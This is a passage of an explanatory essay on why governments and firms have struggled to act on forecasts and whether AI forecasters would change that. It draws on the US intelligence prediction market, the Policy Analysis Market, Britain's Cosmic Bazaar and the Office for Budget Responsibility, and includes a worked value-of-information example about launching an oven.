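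The comparison with intelligence reports may have given the market an unfair advantage. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that the market's forecasters had volunteered, so they were probably better with numbers than the average analyst. They could also update their forecasts, while analysts often had only one chance to answer an urgent request.

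Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent, and sorted each answer under the one or more obstacles it implied.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | What an AI forecaster would change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' careers didn't benefit from using the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them | 15 | Nothing directly |
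| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 14 | It can answer narrower questions and explain its answers |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 | A firm can test it on past decisions |
| The system was hard to use | 2 | It takes minutes and needs no trading |
| The method was hard to trust | 2 | It gives reasons with each forecast |

AI helps most with the two obstacles that few interviewees mentioned. The interviews may understate this benefit, because people who never used the market had little chance to find it awkward. But the agencies also sponsored a second project that asked people for probabilities directly. It was easier to use and more accurate than the market, yet none of the interviewees knew of an attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

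### From the Policy Analysis Market to Cosmic Bazaar

An earlier American project, the Policy Analysis Market, collapsed before anyone could act on its forecasts or ignore them. It grew out of work on prediction markets that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began funding in 2001. The market would have let the public bet on events in eight Middle Eastern countries. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives the growth of Egypt's non-oil economy as an example of what traders might have forecast.

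Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, tells its story in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. His team also wanted bets on combinations of events, including bets on how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and the price of oil. The prices of these bets could have informed a decision about whether to move the troops.

On 28 July 2003, two senators complained that the project would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson says this was false, but a sample screen in the background of the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible topics. Science News reports that the site also invited visitors to suggest topics and listed terrorist attacks and assassinations as possible suggestions. The secretary of defense announced the project's cancellation the next morning.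 According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked whether the accusation was true or whether the team could drop the offending parts.

A government could now ask an AI forecaster the question about Saudi Arabia in private, and no stranger could profit from a killing. But the project also lacked a customer. Hanson's team chose a public market partly because no single agency was strongly interested in working with it, and a cheaper forecast would not have created that interest.

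Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, had a clearer owner. The government launched it in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported more than 10,000 forecasts by 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries. About 200 of them regularly took part each month. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American platform that agreed to compare forecasts with it on a shared set of questions.

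Officials gave one example of Cosmic Bazaar's influence. In October 2020, forecasts about Mozambique suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity than people had assumed, and analysts then looked at the matter more closely. The warning proved right. In this case the forecasts changed what analysts studied rather than a policy, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the platform affected decisions.

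Its current status is unclear. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by the executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, says that the UK has closed "its internal forecasting market" but doesn't name the platform.

### Asking a question that could change the choice

The Swift Centre's director, a former Treasury official, thinks forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of questions that decision-makers never asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who have built AI forecasting tools, including some in government, told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than probabilities.

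One way to find them is to calculate what an answer would be worth. Suppose the oven would gain the firm $3 million if its hinge lasts and lose $5 million if it doesn't, and the directors put the chance that it lasts at 75%. Launching is worth

0.75 × $3 million − 0.25 × $5 million = $1 million

on average, so they would launch. If they could learn for certain whether the hinge lasts, they would launch only when it does, which is worth 0.75 × $3 million, or $2.25 million. The answer is therefore worth up to $1.25 million. A question about steel prices might move the expected gain between $0.5 million and $1.5 million. The firm would launch either way, so for this decision the answer is worth nothing.

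On the same figures, launching pays only if the hinge has more than a 62.5% chance of lasting. One intelligence official told Samotin and colleagues that most important choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. The launch wouldn't depend on that difference either, since both are well below 62.5%, but it would depend on whether the probability is 55% or 70%.

An AI could draft hundreds of questions about the oven and estimate the value of each, if the directors gave it honest figures for what they stood to gain and lose. The directors would still need a short list. An analyst quoted in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* points out that even if AI writes papers in seconds, the people who receive them won't have more time to read.

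Tests of AI question writing have mostly looked at whether the questions are clear. In late 2025 a superforecaster at Good Judgment asked four chatbots for questions about the war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, describes their mistakes:

| Model | Problem with its questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Favoured action by the United Nations, which Russia can veto |
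| Gemini | Assumed that exact casualties and positions would be known |
| Claude | Set a 50% threshold for changes to sanctions without a way to measure them |
| Grok | Often asked things that nobody could settle until long after the fighting |

Adler, who writes forecasting questions for a living, ran an informal test. He expected the models to improve, and newer ones have since replaced those he used.

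*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built at FutureSearch to write forecasting questions and later resolve them. Earlier automated systems relied on regularly published data, such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety of questions. The new system is meant to test AI forecasters, so its questions have to be difficult and possible to resolve. Nobody seems to have tested whether the answers would help anyone make a decision.

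Decision-makers can supply the questions that these tests leave out. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that advises governments, has asked departments to send it questions they care about, such as when a vital computer upgrade will work or how many people will sign up to a flagship scheme. An AI could make each of these questions precise within minutes, but someone would first have to admit that the upgrade might be late.

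### Agreeing on what counts as success

Inexpensive forecasts let the directors ask about several outcomes at once and put off choosing a single measure. For example, the forecasts might show that a launch raises the chance of hitting the profit target from 55% to 62%, and the chance of a safety recall from 1% to 4%.

No forecast can tell the directors how to weigh a recall against a missed target, but a little arithmetic shows where their disagreement matters. If a recall is k times as bad as missing the target, the launch is worthwhile when

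7 > 3k,

so k must be below about 2.3. Two directors who think a recall is half as bad and twice as bad can both vote for the launch. A third, who thinks it is ten times as bad, should vote against it, and better forecasts are unlikely to change her mind.

If the forecasts are only advisory, the directors can vote without agreeing on k. If a decision market makes the decision, the firm has to write down the rule beforehand, because it has no token price to use instead. A written rule also gives people a reason to game it, for example by postponing repairs until after the year in which the firm measures profit.

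AI can give institutions more measures to choose from by making results cheaper to judge. The Policy Analysis Market could cover only the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, charged a lot to judge how much instability each country had suffered. Software like Bosse and colleagues' could read the news and judge this for far more countries. The kitchen firm could use such software to judge whether reviewers consider the oven reliable, though a person would need to settle disputes.

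Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests a similar division of labour for elections. When a voter asks an AI how to vote, it should describe what would probably happen under each candidate and let the voter decide which future is better.

### Who answers for a wrong forecast?

If the AI gives the oven a 62% chance of meeting its target and the oven misses, the forecast may still have been a good one. That is unlikely to reassure shareholders, who will ask the directors why they trusted the software. Shareholders would also want an explanation if the directors had overruled a 40% forecast and the oven then missed its target.

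Forecasts can therefore make a decision harder to defend, whichever way it goes. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded their mistakes. An AI forecaster removes part of that threat, because the forecasts on record are the software's rather than an analyst's, but the manager who acts on them is as exposed as before.

An institution can make somebody answerable for its forecasts. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010, and it also reviews its own errors. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) includes lessons from the energy price shock of 2022 and planned improvements to its methods. Members of Parliament can question the people who run the office. A firm that buys AI forecasts could make its finance director answerable in the same way. The director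 would choose the system, report its record to the board and explain its worst errors.

The firm could also require people to explain themselves when they depart from a forecast. Sixty percent of the interviewees favoured making analysts mention crowd forecasts and say why they disagreed. One thought this would stop officials from cherry-picking evidence as a report moved up the hierarchy. Others expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality or resent it. With AI, the rule would at least be easy to follow, since a relevant forecast would exist for nearly every report.

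No office took that responsibility for the American market. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council managed the market for a while, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped to launch it. The agency's leaders decided that running a permanent service wasn't their job.

### What officials and managers stand to lose

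One interviewee called the intelligence market "disruptive" because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior analyst's. People who have built a career on knowing one region better than anyone else have little to gain from a forecast that doesn't take their rank into account.

Computer models meet the same resistance. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports a talk in which Laura Gilbert, a former member of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, described policy experts dismissing her models. She concluded that experts often rely on personal confidence instead of measured accuracy. This is only her account, and some of the experts may have had good objections.

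Other forecasts never reach the decision-maker. The Swift Centre's director writes that if an official puts a bare percentage into advice for a minister, the private office or a senior colleague will probably send it back as too technical. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. An AI forecaster could turn the percentage into a paragraph of plain English, but vague wording lets readers interpret the forecast however they like.

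Politicians sometimes give up control of forecasts. Future Governance Forum's *Safety in numbers* describes how the coalition government of 2010 moved fiscal forecasting from the Treasury, where ministers could influence it, to the new Office for Budget Responsibility. Ministers gained credibility in return and kept the power to set the fiscal rules. The arrangement resembles Hanson's division between choosing goals and predicting results, except that the forecasts are not binding.

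Ministers can choose not to publish a forecast. In September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without one from the Office for Budget Responsibility, and the pound and government bonds fell sharply. The omission was obvious because the Office normally published a forecast alongside each budget. But outsiders will not notice if managers ignore a private AI forecast.

Most interviewees who complained about lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would start to include it. That is plausible, and it would work for AI forecasts too, but the supporter may leave, as Google's did.

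### Would people trust a machine more?

Alexander hopes that institutions might act on AI forecasts. When a person puts a candidate's chances at 11%, listeners object that nobody could know this so precisely, but science fiction has led them to expect such precision from a computer. An AI forecaster is also a product with a name and a reputation, whereas someone who hires human superforecasters first has to explain what superforecasters are. People may also be slower to suspect a machine of political bias.

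He doubts that AI forecasts will lead to better policy. Governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and he sees no strong reason why adding an AI expert would stop them. Clever people with access to a chatbot still post claims that it would quickly correct. He had himself set aside unwelcome AI forecasts about the treaty his movement wants. In his more hopeful scenario, AI makes good forecasts over many years, which gradually restores the habit of listening to experts.

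In November 2026, Alexander added that politicians are hard to persuade but that effective altruists and rationalists, two movements closely involved in AI safety, would be easy. But the Swift Centre's director writes that effective altruist organisations enjoy reading forecasts and seldom change their decisions because of them. A reader offered one counterexample, an animal welfare fund that forecasts the results of its grants. Even if Alexander is right, the forecasts these groups most need are about AI progress, where AI forecasters have done badly.

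Experiments offer only indirect evidence of whether institutions would act on AI forecasts. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which telling homeowners their flood risk had almost no effect on their willingness to buy insurance. Choo and colleagues found that mere suspicion of manipulation can make managers use market prices badly. Neither experiment involved AI. A direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would give officials the same forecast before a real decision, tell half of them that it came from an AI and half that it came from human experts, and compare what they did.

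Directors who trust AI forecasts could also miss out on the thinking that goes into making them. Harford argues that much of a forecast's value lies in this work, which brings experts and decision-makers together to consider what might happen. He cites research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised. The Swift Centre's director similarly thinks the most useful moment comes when two people in a room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart. Directors could keep that benefit by writing down their own estimates before they see the AI's.

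### Who uses AI forecasters now?

Investors are the clearest users of AI forecasts. FutureSearch and Preseen trade on their own systems' forecasts, and both report large gains. Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the hedge fund Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues described in 2025. The system's published results cover test questions and market prices, so they don't show how much Bridgewater invests based on its forecasts.

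Trading firms avoid most of the obstacles that other institutions face in using forecasts. They have to decide whether a price is too low, they agree that profit is the measure of success, and they bear the losses from their own bets. Their traders can also act within seconds, without a committee. Success in finance is therefore weak evidence that a ministry or a kitchen firm would use the same forecasts.

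Governments have used AI for work related to forecasting. Analysts at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, used to read up to 800 articles a month to find important new technology, and only about 1% proved useful. Dstl's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes the system its team built to automate the search. OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, written with the World Economic Forum, surveyed 167 people who study possible futures for governments, companies and other bodies. Most already used AI to scan for signs of change, analyse data or help write scenarios, and many said it saved them a lot of time. None of these tasks requires a probability, and the time saved doesn't show that an AI forecast would change a minister's mind.

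Many other uses are still proposals. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, recommends using AI to track the risk of conflict and work out what might follow a sudden shock, especially in regions that intelligence agencies rarely watch. FutureSearch's forecasts about eight chief executives were a demonstration, and no board is known to have acted on them. There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which a government or an ordinary company compared its decisions with and without an AI forecaster.

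Good public forecasts have gone unused before. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", and that no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's markets on COVID-19. He expects chatbots to do better because people already consult them. Someone who asks Gemini whether new tariffs will survive in court, or asks ChatGPT about the risks in a business plan, is getting a forecast even if the answer gives no percentage. Managers may already be acting on many such answers. Most of these answers lack a probability or a date, so nobody can score them later.
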